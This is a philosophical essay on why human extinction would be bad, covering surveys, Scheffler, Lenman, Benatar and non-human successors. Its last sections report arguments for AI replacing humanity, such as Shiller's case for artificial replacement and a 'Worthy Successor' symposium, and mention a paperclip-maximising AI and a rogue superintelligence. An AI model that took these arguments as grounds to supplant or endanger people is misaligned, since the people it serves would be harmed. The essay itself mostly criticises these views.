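Knutzen says that unfinished work could have some weight even if welfare considerations almost always outweighed it, but he does not say how much weight it should have.

In *Why prevent human extinction?*, Fanciullo (2024) argues against all views that count some value besides the welfare of future lives. He is responding to Frick, Scheffler, and Kaczmarek and Beard, but the argument also applies to progress-value. He begins with a future in which every life is barely worth living, which seems better than extinction. He then replaces the lives one at a time with lives that are barely *not* worth living, until all of them are bad. If only welfare counts, the future becomes worse than extinction as soon as the bad outweighs the good. If something else counts too, it becomes worse only after more lives have been replaced.

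For example, a future might contain 100 lives, 46 worth 1 each and 54 worth –1 each, for a total of –8. If scientific progress adds 10, the future has a total value of 2 and is better than extinction, although most people in it have lives that are not worth living. Fanciullo thinks this is implausible, and that it would be arbitrary to avoid it by counting the extra value only when welfare is high enough.

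The restriction is less arbitrary than he suggests. The 54 people suffer for the discoveries, and a theory of the universe does not make up for lives that are bad for them, which is a good reason not to let progress outweigh their misery. It is much harder to say how many bad lives a future can contain before its progress stops counting. If progress added only half a unit, it could only break ties between good and bad lives. The problem would then almost disappear, but progress would hardly ever affect what anyone should do.

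Someone who accepts the opportunity cost view might need to give unfinished business only a small weight, because future happiness already gives her a powerful reason to prevent extinction. Bennett needs to give it much more, because he thinks that the misery of future people counts against creating them, while their happiness does not count in favour of it. Any realistic future will contain some miserable people. Unless he lets the happy lives offset the miserable ones, unfinished business has to outweigh all that misery by itself, and "it would be a shame" hardly seems a strong enough reason.

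### What people say about extinction

Schubert and colleagues tested Parfit's prediction. They randomly divided 1,251 people in Britain into five groups and asked one group, of 257 people, to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. They used 80 per cent instead of Parfit's 99 to make recovery more plausible. People who ranked the outcomes in the expected order then said which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80 per cent dying or the one between 80 per cent and everyone dying. The researchers counted people as finding extinction "uniquely bad" if they chose the second.

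The other four groups saw different versions. In one, the catastrophe killed zebras. In another, it left people unable to have children. The third group saw a reminder to consider the long-term consequences. The fourth was told that if humanity survived, it would have a very long future, better than today in every conceivable way, without war, crime or sadness. The researchers repeated the study with 855 Americans.

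| Version | British people who found extinction uniquely bad | Americans who found extinction uniquely bad |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe kills people | 23% (50 of 213) | 19% (27 of 144) |
| Catastrophe kills zebras | 44% (98 of 221) | 35% (55 of 159) |
| Catastrophe sterilises people | 47% (97 of 208) | 29% (44 of 153) |
| Reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% (97 of 193) | 39% (58 of 147) |
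| Very good future if humanity survives | 77% (165 of 215) | 67% (105 of 157) |

Parfit was right about what most people would say, but reminding people about the future doubled the proportion who agreed with him, which suggests that many of the others had not been thinking about the future at all. The zebra result fits this explanation, since people probably dwell less on the deaths of individual zebras. In the basic version, 24 of 65 Oxford students found extinction uniquely bad, a somewhat higher proportion than among the general public. When the future was described as very good, 63 of 82 did. Among people who considered reducing the risk of extinction and similar disasters the most important cause, 24 of 28 found extinction uniquely bad without any prompting.

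The opportunity cost view predicts the large effect of the very good future, because the description promises much more happiness. The effect is weaker evidence for explanations based on stories. A future without war or sadness is a kind of happy ending, so some participants may have responded to the ending and not to the amount of happiness, and the study can't separate the two. The description also didn't mention any project that people would complete. Unlike the reminder, it said that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, so concern for culture may explain part of the difference between 50 and 77 per cent. To test Knutzen's idea, researchers would have to describe two equally long and happy futures, one where people answer the great open questions of science and one where they never learn anything new.

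Newer surveys come closer to his question. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports that about two thirds of American and 70 per cent of Chinese participants thought extinction within the next century would be bad. In one survey, 185 Americans rated a list of possible reasons. Those they endorsed most strongly included the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations and the pain of the people who would die. The first of these is ambiguous, because some participants may have regretted the waste of existing achievements, such as vaccines and libraries, whereas Knutzen's explanation concerns the discoveries that nobody would live to make.

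## Does it matter when and how humanity ends?

People who regret the discoveries that extinction would prevent have a reason to want humanity to last longer, but they can't expect it to last for ever. Handfield points out that in about five billion years the sun will swell and engulf the earth, and that people who had moved to another star would eventually face the same problem there. So asking whether extinction next century would be bad means comparing it with extinction at some later date.

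### Scheffler's two cases

In *The Afterlife*, the American philosopher Samuel Scheffler (2012) argues that people depend, more than they realise, on humanity outlasting them. He asks readers to suppose that they will live out a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after they die. He thinks most people would be horrified for their families and friends, and would also lose interest in much of what they were doing, even though they would not live to see the disaster. A cancer researcher would know that a cure might take decades to find and that hardly anyone would live to benefit from it. Novelists would lose their future readers, and fewer couples would want children. Scheffler suggests that such activities would matter less to us, in the sense that we would see less reason to take part in them, care less how they went and be less sure that they were worth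 doing.

Scheffler's other case does not depend on violent deaths. It comes from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which nobody has given birth for more than twenty-five years. Everyone alive can still have a normal lifespan, yet most people sink into apathy, and even sex loses much of its appeal. Scheffler finds this broadly plausible. Everyone now alive will die before very long, but no government treats this as an emergency. If the end of births would be a catastrophe, he concludes, then in some respects people care more that strangers will be born than that they themselves will survive.

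An obvious reply is that people have always known they will die, whereas the end of births would come as a shock. Scheffler doubts that this explains much, because he thinks people who grew up knowing they were the last generation would lack confidence from the start in what they did.

Nobody can test Scheffler's claims, and a novel is weak evidence of how people would behave. The claim about cancer research hardly needs a test, because a cure is worth less if few people will live to use it. The claim about everyday pleasures is more doubtful, since people who know they are dying can still enjoy a good dinner. Scheffler could answer that they enjoy it in a world that is going to continue, but it is hard to see why their enjoyment should depend on that.

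### How long a future is long enough?

In both of Scheffler's cases, extinction comes within a lifetime or soon after, so it is unclear what they imply about an extinction 3,000 years away. His view might even seem to make every finite future too short. Reviewing Scheffler's *Death and the Afterlife* in Boston Review, the philosopher Mark Johnston argued that bare survival could not be enough, since people would be just as demoralised to learn that their descendants would be docile food for aliens. Sinclair (2020), in *Why should we care if humans die out?*, also reads Scheffler as requiring descendants who can flourish and carry on what people do now.

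But if each generation can flourish only when the next one does, the last generation can't flourish, because nobody comes after it. Then neither can the generation before it, and so on back to the present. Johnston compared this to a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays early investors with later investors' money and collapses when nobody new joins. He thinks people can flourish in a finite world, so he rejects the claim that one generation's flourishing requires the next's.

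Kauppinen (2014), in *Flourishing and Finitude*, keeps more of Scheffler's view. He thinks that people need a realistic prospect of making a positive difference to later generations, but that those generations need not flourish. People in the second-to-last generation can therefore do worthwhile medical research even if their children, who will be the last, lead rather empty lives.

Kauppinen supports this with an imagined case he calls a Reset Event, in which a catastrophe destroys every trace of human culture and kills everyone except a few babies, whom friendly animals raise. The babies' descendants might flourish and develop something like science and art, but nothing people did before the catastrophe would have helped them. He thinks this prospect should demoralise people about as much as extinction would.

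He also denies that the difference people make has to last for ever. On his view, each activity has a *meaning horizon*, a point beyond which further generations no longer affect how worthwhile the activity is now. He supposes that cancer research might have just as much point if it will benefit 100 future generations as if it will benefit 101. This is odd as a claim about how much good the research does, since a cure relieves more suffering the longer people use it. It is more plausible as a claim about the researcher's own life, since she would hardly conclude that she had wasted her career if she learned that humanity would die out in 3,000 years. Kauppinen does present the claim as a matter of self-interest.

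Suppose the value of what people do never depends on more than the next three generations. If humanity has 100 generations, the first 97 have at least three after them, so the eventual end doesn't reduce the value of their work. Each of the last three loses more than the one before. Kauppinen thinks the very last people may have to make do with short-term pleasures and one another's company, which he calls "licking the honey", a phrase borrowed from Tolstoy. This may be too gloomy, since a nurse in the last generation could still comfort a frightened patient, and an astronomer could find out whether there was life on another planet.

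### Lenman on sooner and later

Whether humanity lasts 100 generations or 1,000, the last three would bear the loss. Lenman (2002), in *On becoming extinct*, argues similarly that the timing of extinction doesn't matter impersonally. He agrees that people have good reason to want successors, and Handfield reports that he compares their disappointment at having none to that of a couple who planned to raise children and then discover that they can't. But some generation has to suffer this disappointment, and Lenman writes that "from an impersonal standpoint, it makes no very obvious difference" when that happens.

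Lenman also denies that early extinction would be like a person dying young. A child of six will grow up if she lives, but a species has no fixed course of development, so its "childhood" is just whatever came early. Figures in Leslie's *The risk that humans will soon be extinct* (2010) help to illustrate this. If humanity spread across the galaxy, perhaps one in 100,000 of all humans who ever live would have lived as early as people alive today. If it died out soon, about a tenth of all humans who ever live would be alive today. The same lives we lead now would fall in humanity's childhood if it spread and in its old age if it died out soon.

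Lenman allows that early extinction might be tragic if history had a goal, but thinks few people still believe it has one. But the timing of extinction can matter even if history as a whole has no goal. If everyone had died in 1970, the campaign against smallpox would have stopped seven years short of success. Knutzen's argument relies only on unfinished projects like this one.

Handfield agrees with Lenman that every possible history ends with some disappointed generation, but he points out that postponing extinction benefits the people who would otherwise have been last, because someone will now carry on their work. Postponing it does not make the new last generation worse off, because they would not otherwise have existed. So whenever extinction is close, the people alive at the time have a reason to put it off.

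Someone who holds the opportunity cost view will still think that 1,000 happy generations are far better than 100.

However, a longer history does not seem better in itself. Handfield compares a population the size of New York City's with one the size of Swindon's that lasts much longer. He stipulates that each life in one matches an equally good life in the other, and he sees no reason to prefer the longer history. If he is right, extra centuries are valuable only because of what happens in them.

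### Should humanity stop while it is ahead?

The extra centuries might add nothing to history's value, or even reduce it. If history is valuable partly because people complete important work, there is no more value of that kind to gain once the work is done. If it is valuable partly because its conflicts are resolved, later events could spoil the resolution, as a needless sequel can spoil a film. Handfield quotes the philosopher Thomas Hurka on Muhammad Ali's late fights against Larry Holmes and Trevor Berbick, in which Ali boxed well by most men's standards but far below his own. Many people think his career would have been better without those fights. By the same reasoning, humanity might do better to die out at its peak than to continue for another ten thousand mediocre years.

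A simple formula makes the problem clearer. Let the value of a history be

V = W + kS

where W is the total well-being in it, S is the value of its shape, and k is the weight that shape has compared with well-being. History A ends soon after people finish their most important work, with W = 100 and S = 30. History B is the same up to that point but then trails off through several more generations of pleasant, uneventful lives, so W = 130 and S = 0. The numbers are only illustrative, since nobody knows how to measure shape. A is worth 100 + 30k and B is worth 130, so A is better only if k exceeds 1. If k is 0.5, A is worth 115 and B is better. If k is 2, A is worth 160 and B is worse.

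Someone who sets k above 1 has to say it would be better if the people in B's extra generations had never lived, although they enjoy their lives and harm nobody. This looks like the mistake people made when they rated Jen's life lower for having five additional pleasant years. A smaller k avoids the result in this example but not in others. If the extra generations added only 3 to W, A would be better whenever k was above 0.1. As long as shape has any weight and trailing off ruins it, adding a small enough group of happy people will make the history worse overall.

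Fanciullo objects to views that add another value to welfare because they allow this kind of conflict, but counting only welfare doesn't rule out an early end to humanity either. Da Silva (2015) argues in *Offsetting the Harms of Extinction* that large enough gains for people alive now could outweigh the loss of a long and happy future. If the present generation could gain 40 units of well-being by using up resources that would have given its descendants 30, adding up well-being would favour doing so, even if humanity then died out.

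The comparison with Ali is weaker than it looks, because the same man fought all of Ali's fights. If he had retired earlier and someone else had boxed as badly as he did in his last fights, nobody would think the other man had spoiled Ali's career. The people in B's later generations are likewise different people from those who finished the great work, and they have their own lives to lead. Once they exist, they have a claim to go on living and to have children if they want to, and telling them that history had a better shape without them would not answer that claim. People who never exist have no claims, so this does not show that anyone must create them, but it makes it hard to see what their existence would spoil.

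People may also be wrong to think their work is finished. In 1894 the American physicist Albert Michelson said that physicists had probably established most of the great underlying principles of their subject. Within thirty-five years they had discovered relativity and quantum mechanics. Handfield replies that there are physical limits to what people can achieve, so they could eventually become very confident that they had reached their peak. That may be so in the distant future, but even then people could take up projects that nobody had thought of.

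A long quiet period need not be a decline. George Eliot ends *Middlemarch* with a finale that describes what became of her characters after the main events, and nothing in it undoes the plot. If B's later generations are an epilogue of this kind, S stays at 30 and B is worth 130 + 30k, which is more than A is worth however much shape counts. The novelist who lived contentedly for ten years after finishing her book is a similar case. Later generations would damage the shape of history if they undid what earlier people had achieved, for example by bringing back slavery, but not if they simply lived less remarkable lives. Handfield's own example of such damage is descendants who destroy the greatest works of art and replace them with kitsch.

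Handfield thinks people will eventually have a different reason to stop. He divides a generation's well-being into private goods (p), which people produce and enjoy within that generation, and shared goods (s), which they receive when later generations carry on their projects:

w = p + s

Suppose people on a dying planet have p = 5. If they are the last generation, s = 0. If they have children, s = 3, but the children will have p = −6 and no successors. Having children raises the parents' well-being from 5 to 8 but creates people whose lives are worse than nothing. The parents have a reason to continue for the sake of their projects, but from an impartial point of view it would be better to stop. Handfield expects people to face this conflict if humanity lasts long enough. He may well be right, but the reason for stopping is the children's suffering, which would be just as strong a reason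 if the human story were unfinished.

### Does the manner of the ending matter?

One extinction can be worse than another largely because of what happens to the people who live through it. Masny mentions intense suffering, premature death and despair. Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, counts only harms to existing people, so on her view some ways of dying out would be much worse than others. The blog post *The Extinction of the Human Species Won't Matter* suggests that disaster films have made people too ready to think extinction matters by dwelling on the process of dying out.

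How humanity ends could also matter apart from any suffering involved. Suppose a burst of radiation from a distant star kills everyone painlessly in their sleep. In another history, everyone dies just as painlessly on the same night because a few officials launch a weapon. Most people would think the second history ended worse, and Trisel would agree, because he wants humanity to perish "through no fault of their own". Part of the difference is that the officials did something terribly wrong. Their act also defeats the work of everyone who had tried to prevent such a war, whereas nobody had been trying to stop the burst of radiation.

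Saying that humanity had destroyed itself would still be misleading. A diplomat who spent her career on disarmament would not be to blame, and neither would anyone who had died centuries earlier. The fault would belong to the officials and perhaps to those who gave them the weapon. The ending would therefore be bad mostly because of what those people did and how it harmed everyone else. It would not show that the rest of history had been worthless.

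Unlike a sudden catastrophe, a slow decline would give people time to finish some of their work, look after one another and get used to what was happening. It would also give them time to despair, and the last of them would grow old with nobody young enough to nurse them. In a column for The Point during the coronavirus pandemic, the philosopher Agnes Callard argues that the last generation will have to be braver than people are now. Her example is the passengers on United Airlines Flight 93, who attacked their hijackers on 11 September 2001, and the plane crashed in a field instead of into the Capitol. Unlike the last generation, the passengers knew that other people would live on. Callard admits that she doesn't know what the last people could care about passionately. They could at least care about each other, since most of the people the passengers saved were their contemporaries, not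 people of the distant future.

A voluntary last generation could avoid both violence and shock, and Finneron-Burns would see nothing wrong with it. But it is hard to imagine everyone making that choice. If 99.9 per cent of 8 billion people chose to have no children, 8 million would be left who might want them, easily enough to continue the species. Extinction would then happen only if someone prevented them from having children, so it would no longer be voluntary. Even if everyone agreed, their reasons would matter. History would end in defeat if people gave up having children because they couldn't bear their own lives, but it would be sad and admirable if they did so to spare their children a dying planet.

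### Might extinction be good?

The philosopher David Benatar argues in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006) that it is always a harm to come into existence. Suppose a couple could have a son who would be happy apart from one painful illness. If they have him, his happiness is good and his pain is bad. If they don't have him, Benatar thinks the absence of the pain is good, even though nobody enjoys it, while the absence of the happiness isn't bad, because nobody misses it. So not having him has an advantage and no disadvantage. Benatar concludes that it would be better if humanity died out sooner. He wants this to happen by people having fewer children, not by killing, because people who already exist have an interest in continuing to live.

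Benatar's argument explains why it seems wrong to create a child who will be miserable but not wrong to decline to create a happy one. Bennett's view explains this more simply, and doesn't require us to say that an absence is good when it is good for nobody. Benatar also has to accept that a long, joyful life containing one pinprick is worse than no life at all, which is hard to believe.

The American philosopher Todd May argued in The New York Times in 2018 that human extinction might be a tragedy and still make the world better. It would be a tragedy because art, science and much else of value would disappear. It might make the world better because people cause so much suffering to other animals, for instance through factory farming. May compares humanity to a tragic character who does something terrible yet keeps the audience's sympathy. He doesn't think that people now alive should die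 for the animals' sake, and he treats having no more children as a separate question. He is right that any account of a good ending should include the animals, which Trisel and Setiya both largely leave out. But people could close factory farms without dying out, and wild animals would continue to suffer after people were gone.

In *Would Extinction be so Bad?*, Roger Crisp imagines an asteroid that would end all life on earth unless the reader chose to deflect it. The suffering of wild animals therefore counts in the decision too. Following a test from the philosopher C. I. Lewis, Crisp imagines living through all the pleasant and painful experiences that the future would contain, and says he would not want to. He then asks readers to consider an hour of torture by electric shock, and thinks it reasonable to hold that no amount of pleasure could make up for it. If so, the best outcome would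 be for the asteroid to hit.

Many survivors of torture are glad to be alive, which suggests that some good things can outweigh even torture. Crisp partly anticipates this reply by quoting the writer Harriet Martineau, who suffered terribly from a tumour and found that she could not remember the pain once it had gone. Survivors may therefore underestimate how bad their torture was. But forgetting pain in this way makes everyone's judgement less reliable, including the judgement that nothing could outweigh an hour of torture. Imagining all these experiences in a single life also leaves out part of the problem, because one person's happiness does not compensate another for being tortured. Crisp concludes only that extinction might be good and that philosophers should think about it more.

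### Why nobody may bring about a good ending

Suppose a woman wins the prize she has worked for all her life and goes to bed happier than she has ever been. If she died that night, her life story might have a perfect ending, but killing her in her sleep would still be murder. Velleman may be right that a person can reasonably accept dying with some good weeks still to come, but people can make that choice only about their own lives.

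The same is true of humanity, except that there would be billions of victims. People have rights against being killed, even if killing them would give history a better shape, and no government or committee has the authority to decide for everyone that history should end. Killing everyone at humanity's peak would not even produce a good ending. On Trisel's account humanity has to perish through no fault of its own, and on Setiya's it has to achieve justice. The killing would violate both conditions.

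Someone might try to avoid this objection by secretly making everyone infertile after people had finished their work and come to accept death, so that nobody would die early. But millions of couples would lose the children they wanted, and everyone would lose the successors whose importance Scheffler and Lenman describe. The people responsible would also have to be certain that the work was finished, because nobody could correct the mistake if they were as wrong as Michelson. If they waited and turned out to have been right, humanity would only have continued for longer after finishing its work.

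A generation whose descendants would face only misery might be right to have no children, but that would be for its members to decide. People can accept that humanity will end without helping to end it, just as a healthy person can write a will and still look both ways before crossing the road. Callard wants scientists and politicians to delay the last generation for as long as possible while philosophers and other humanists help people prepare for it.

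## Could a non-human successor carry on or complete human history?

A successor here means any non-human population that comes after humanity and takes over its place or its projects. It could be distant descendants who are no longer *Homo sapiens*, an unrelated species that has learned to read human books, or machines that people built. If a successor can carry on human history, work that the last generation of humans leaves unfinished may still be completed.

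### What makes later events part of the same story?

To carry on human history, a successor needs a closer connection to humanity than the kind Danto made between 1618 and 1648 by describing one event in terms of the other. If aliens work out the laws of motion a million years from now, it will become true that Newton knew those laws long before the aliens did, but nobody would say that the aliens had carried on the history of human physics. The most likely candidates for the closer connection are descent, memory, inherited projects, shared values and recognition by the successor.

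Descent is the most familiar connection between humans and a possible successor, but it is neither sufficient nor necessary for carrying on human history. Every human being descends from creatures who were not human, so a change of species does not have to break off a history. But in Kauppinen's Reset Event, the babies' descendants are as human as anyone alive today, and they carry on nothing that people did before the catastrophe. Descent isn't necessary because an unrelated successor can continue what others began, as when an apprentice takes over a bakery and keeps it going. The owner's son could instead inherit the building and end the business by turning it into flats.

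Remembering human history is not enough to carry it on. After Jean-François Champollion worked out how to read Egyptian hieroglyphs in the 1820s, Europeans learned a great deal about the pharaohs, but they did not carry on the history of ancient Egypt by reading about it. Similarly, an unrelated species that dug up our libraries might know us as well as Egyptologists know the pharaohs without continuing anything we were doing.

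The readers would carry on human history if they took up the work they read about. Newton wasn't related to Kepler, but he carried on Kepler's work by explaining the laws Kepler had found. Carrying on work requires influence as well as similarity, which is why the aliens don't qualify.

Two countries can share values without sharing a history, as when each abolishes slavery without having heard of the other. A successor's values matter more to whether people would welcome what it does than to whether it carries on their history. Few physicists would welcome a successor that used our physics to build instruments of torture, even though it would be carrying on our physics.

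A successor might also recognise its connection to human history. *Epistle to the Successor* (Chakrabarti, 2025) is a letter to future AI systems that gives reasons for preserving humanity that are not meant to depend on a human point of view. A successor that understood such a letter would know whose place it had taken. But a vaccinator in Somalia in 1977 could help to finish Jenner's work without having heard of Jenner, so a successor could finish a project without knowing who began it. It would need to know and care about earlier people only if the project was to remember them or to put right what had happened to them.

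Inherited projects therefore seem to be the most important connection, and a successor could inherit some but not others. It might continue our mathematics for ten thousand years but let our music die out at once. In that case, there may be no single answer to whether human history is still going on.

### Could a machine be one of us?

Promises about humanity's distant future are often unclear about whose future it will be. Toby Ord writes that trillions of years lie ahead of us. *The End Is Only the Beginning*, in The American Scholar, objects that the catch "lies in the word us", because creatures who need oxygen, water and food could never reach other galaxies.

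Sauchelli, in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, thinks that whether "us" could include some AI systems depends on what kind of thing a person is. Animalists hold that each of us is a human organism, so no silicon machine could be one of us. Defenders of the psychological approach hold that each of us is a mind or self whose survival depends on continuity in such things as memories, intentions and character. If such minds can run on a computer, a machine could be one of us.

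Animalism is hard to reconcile with what people who worry about extinction tend to believe. Sauchelli quotes the philosopher Hilary Greaves, who thinks that our successors evolving into a distinct species would not in itself be cause for concern. An animalist can agree by widening the category of humanity to include any organisms properly related to *Homo sapiens*, for example by ancestry and by the ability to appreciate and develop our culture. But Sauchelli imagines an environment so damaged that people can survive only by gradually replacing everything except the upper parts of their brains with artificial material. Even the wider form of animalism implies that humanity would have died out, although these people might remember their childhoods and love the same husbands and wives. He suspects that many who worry about extinction would not call this extinction.

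Sauchelli doesn't choose between the two theories, but he doubts that present AI systems could be some of us, because he is not convinced that a digital system can have the kind of conscious experience that matters to our identity.

The question is urgent for someone deciding whether to have most of her body replaced, since she wants to know whether she will wake up afterwards. It matters less for history, which has always passed from some people to others. A successor could carry on humanity's work without being human, just as Newton carried on Kepler's work without being Kepler. The ending also wouldn't be good just because the successor was one of us. Sauchelli allows that it might be a catastrophe if machines that counted as some of us violently destroyed every *Homo sapiens*. The victims would be no better off for having been killed by their own kind.

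### The case for creating successors

The roboticist Hans Moravec gave artificial heirs their best-known name in his book *Mind Children* (1988). Jan Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025) quotes him as saying that future machines alarmed him less than they alarmed others because he considered them "our progeny". Most parents hope that their children will outlive them, but they don't usually think that they should die early to make room for them.

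Derek Shiller came close to that conclusion in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017). He argued that we have a strong moral reason to give future generations a much better world if we can do so without sacrificing much ourselves. If people learn to make artificial creatures with whatever traits they choose, those creatures could have much better lives than humans. Shiller concluded that we should then bring about our own extinction so that the planet's resources could go to them.

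Suppose the earth could support either 10 billion human lives at a well-being of 5 or 10 billion artificial lives at 8. The totals are 50 billion and 80 billion, so the opportunity cost view favours the artificial lives. Someone who accepts the intuition of neutrality sees no gain in creating either population, only a loss to people now alive, which would be substantial if they wanted children and successors of their own. Even if Shiller is right about the total, it doesn't follow that anyone may impose extinction on people who refuse it.

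Kraut thinks we should perpetuate humanity because of the benefits that human life offers. The philosopher Timothy Murphy objected that if the benefits are the reason, we may have to replace human beings with descendants who could enjoy greater ones. The same objection applies to anyone who defends humanity only by pointing to the good things in human lives.

In *Human Extinction and AI* (2024), Lavazza and Vilaça discuss Murphy's objection and want artificial successors only as a fallback. They have in mind a threat slow enough to leave people time to prepare, such as runaway climate change or a series of incurable viruses. They hold that human beings collectively have great intrinsic value, and that if extinction is going to destroy that value, people should try to save at least part of it.

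Lavazza and Vilaça take their model from Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which a mother plans for a robot to replace her gravely ill daughter by learning to behave exactly as the girl does. They imagine humanoid robots that receive a person's memories as stories, images, sounds and smells, and her character traits from the record of her life. Other robots would not copy any particular person but would carry general knowledge of the human world. People probably couldn't build billions of robots, so they would have to decide whom to copy. Copying only the young would lose the experience of the old, and Lavazza and Vilaça doubt that a population of kind and submissive robots would make the best society.

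Lavazza and Vilaça would let a machine-learning algorithm select the traits of a flourishing society, because they think experts are biased and majority votes could hardly settle such a question. But the algorithm can do this only if someone has trained it on some idea of flourishing, and people disagree about what flourishing is. Lavazza and Vilaça suggest that people could vote to rely on the algorithm, which might make its choice legitimate but would not make it right.

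Alexandre Erler's commentary, *AI Successors Worth Creating?* (2024), raises the worry that preparing for extinction would use up effort better spent on preventing it. Erler accepts that some preparation may be wise as insurance, since nobody can be certain of preventing extinction. He is more sceptical of Lavazza and Vilaça's suggestion that a network of artificial successors might stop a rogue superintelligence, because if people could build machines able to do that, they could use the same machines to save humanity.

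### Four successors

Suppose an incurable virus painlessly ends humanity while physics is still unfinished and many historical injustices remain unrepaired. Four different populations might come next:

- *Heirs* are conscious machines that inherit our memories and projects and care about both.
- *Finishers* are conscious machines that complete our science, starting from our results, but care nothing for us.
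- *Strangers* are happy minds with no link to us, such as a species that evolves long afterwards and never finds a trace of human beings.
- *Automata* are machines that copy much of what people did but have no experience at all.

Suppose, for simplicity, that each population lasts for 1,000 generations of 10 billion members. Each heir or finisher has a well-being of 5, and each stranger has 8. Automata have none, assuming that well-being requires experience.

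| Successor | Closure | Progress-value | Repair of injustice | Total well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heirs | They can answer most of the questions that human history raised | Yes | Some | 50 trillion |
| Finishers | They answer the scientific questions only | Yes | None | 50 trillion |
| Strangers | None | None for our projects | None | 80 trillion |
| Automata | They may record answers, but nobody understands them | Little or none | None that anyone could appreciate | 0 |

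The tests' results differ most for the strangers. Their total is the highest by 30 trillion, so they are the best successors on the opportunity cost view. But on the other three tests, human history ends exactly as it would have if nobody had come after it. If a novelist dies halfway through a book and a happy couple moves into her flat, their happiness is valuable, but it doesn't bring the book any closer to being finished.

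A population could also complete human history while being miserable. Suppose the heirs do everything listed for them in the table, but they grieve endlessly for the people who made them and each has a well-being of –1. Human history would then have the best ending of the four, but total well-being would be minus 10 trillion. Nobody should create ten trillion miserable beings to give human history a better ending. Fanciullo's objection to offsetting bad lives with other values is most convincing here, because the heirs would suffer for the sake of someone else's history.

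Knutzen and Setiya would disagree about the finishers, who complete the project that Knutzen discusses most. The finishers fail Setiya's standard because they do nothing to reconcile anyone to human history. If they know about the slave trade at all, they know it only as a fact about the species whose equations they found useful.

Even the heirs could do very little to repair past wrongs, because most chances to compensate the wronged or their descendants disappear when human beings die out. The heirs could clear an innocent man's name and publish the truth about a massacre, but they could not return land to a people who no longer existed. Their own society might be perfectly just, and slaves who hoped that their children would be free might have been glad to know that somebody would be, but the heirs' freedom would not be the freedom those slaves had hoped for.

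How people design the heirs could remove some of the remaining chances. Lavazza and Vilaça hope for a society as free as possible of our present flaws, with robots that do not absorb antisocial tendencies, though they expect human culture to keep influencing it. If the designers also left out the memory of human crimes, the heirs might be very kind but not know there was anything to put right.

Trisel's kind of closure doesn't depend on who comes next. The last humans might accept their deaths whether they expected heirs, strangers or nobody to follow them, and a successor could not accept those deaths for them. Expecting heirs might help, however, since many people find it easier to die when they can leave their work to someone they trust.

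### Must human beings reach the goal?

Machines that completed physics could plausibly count as finishing a project that humans began. One might object that a relay team cannot win if a runner from another team carries the baton over the line, so the win would belong to the machines and not to humanity. But Kepler and Newton were on the same team only because Newton took up a problem that Kepler had worked on, and it is hard to see why a machine could not join in the same way. The machines' indifference to us would not disqualify them either, because many human scientists use old results without caring about the people who found them.

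A better reason to insist on human beings is that some goals concern them. A cancer researcher wants people to stop dying of cancer, and no successor can achieve this for her once there are no people. The same is true of ending human poverty or reconciling two human communities, and people usually think such projects the most urgent. A successor might still be able to take over physics, because conscious machines might comprehend nature as well as we could.

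Human physicists might still want to be the ones who work out how the universe began. A mathematician who has worked on a theorem for thirty years has reason to be disappointed if a rival proves it first, even though mathematics gains just as much. Humanity could have a similar reason to regret that others finished its science, but this regret seems small beside the value of somebody understanding how the universe began. If only progress-value counted, extinction would be much less bad if successors finished human science than if nobody did.

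It would remain a great loss for other reasons. Human friendship and human music had perpetuation-value, and the finishers care for neither.

Whether a biological successor does better than a machine also depends on what it inherits. Our own descendants might evolve so gradually that there was never a last human generation, and each generation might teach the next its languages and physics. They would then be full heirs. An unrelated species could also become an heir if it found our libraries while it was still working on the questions they discussed. Lavazza and Vilaça suggest that human knowledge could be a gift to visiting extraterrestrials, but it would be useful to them only if they didn't already have better libraries.

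### Does a story need someone who can appreciate it?

Automata can differ greatly. In *Should The Future Be Human?*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes one extreme, an unconscious AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. It makes no art, has no interest in philosophy, and erases all records of human history because it can use their atoms. Lavazza and Vilaça imagine robots much more like us. They think these robots would probably not be conscious as humans are, but would hold conversations, behave morally and extend human knowledge.

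Erler doubts that this would be worth much more. He asks how many people would choose to live longer if they had to spend the extra years like sleepwalkers, unaware of anything they did. They might finish an ambitious novel in that condition, but neither they nor anyone else would ever consciously read it. He also imagines a world full of systems like AlphaZero, the program that taught itself to play chess at a superhuman level. Each system would advance some field of science or culture further than ever before, with no conscious observer to notice.

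Philosophers who reject hedonism could dispute this. Erler concedes that if knowledge and achievement are good apart from how they feel, an unconscious system might conceivably have them. But a machine with no experience seems to have only an elaborate record of the answer, like the vault of facts that nobody reads.

None of this implies that past human lives were good only if someone later learns of them. But new chapters of history add value only if someone experiences them or learns of them.

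Lavazza and Vilaça make a more promising case for unconscious successors when they suggest that such automata might restart life from its chemical components and guide its evolution towards conscious beings like us. The automata's work would then be worthwhile even though they were not conscious themselves, just as keeping a seed bank is worthwhile if someone may eventually plant the seeds.

People may not be able to tell whether the successor they have built is conscious. Lavazza and Vilaça discuss a test by Susan Schneider and Edwin Turner that looks for signs of consciousness in how a machine handles ideas such as reincarnation and swapping bodies. They point out that advanced language models could easily pass unless their training had restricted them, because the models have learned from people who talk about such things. A generation could therefore die wrongly believing that its successors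 were conscious, and nobody would ever discover the mistake.

That risk is much easier to justify when extinction is certain, because successors that might be unconscious are probably better than nothing, as long as they are unlikely to suffer. If humanity could have survived, replacing it would exchange people who certainly have experiences for machines that may have none. Erler suggests reading Lavazza and Vilaça's proposal as a reason to develop conscious successors, whose value would be much less doubtful, though people would still need a way to know whether they had succeeded.

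### The dispute over AI succession

Some people want machines to replace humanity even if humanity could survive. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a symposium in New York in September 2025 about creating a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to take their place. The organiser, AI market researcher Dan Faggella, compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch that carries it. If AI could carry the flame further, he asked, shouldn't we let it? The audience included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. When Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told them he wanted AI to remain a tool, Faggella replied that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with Carson.

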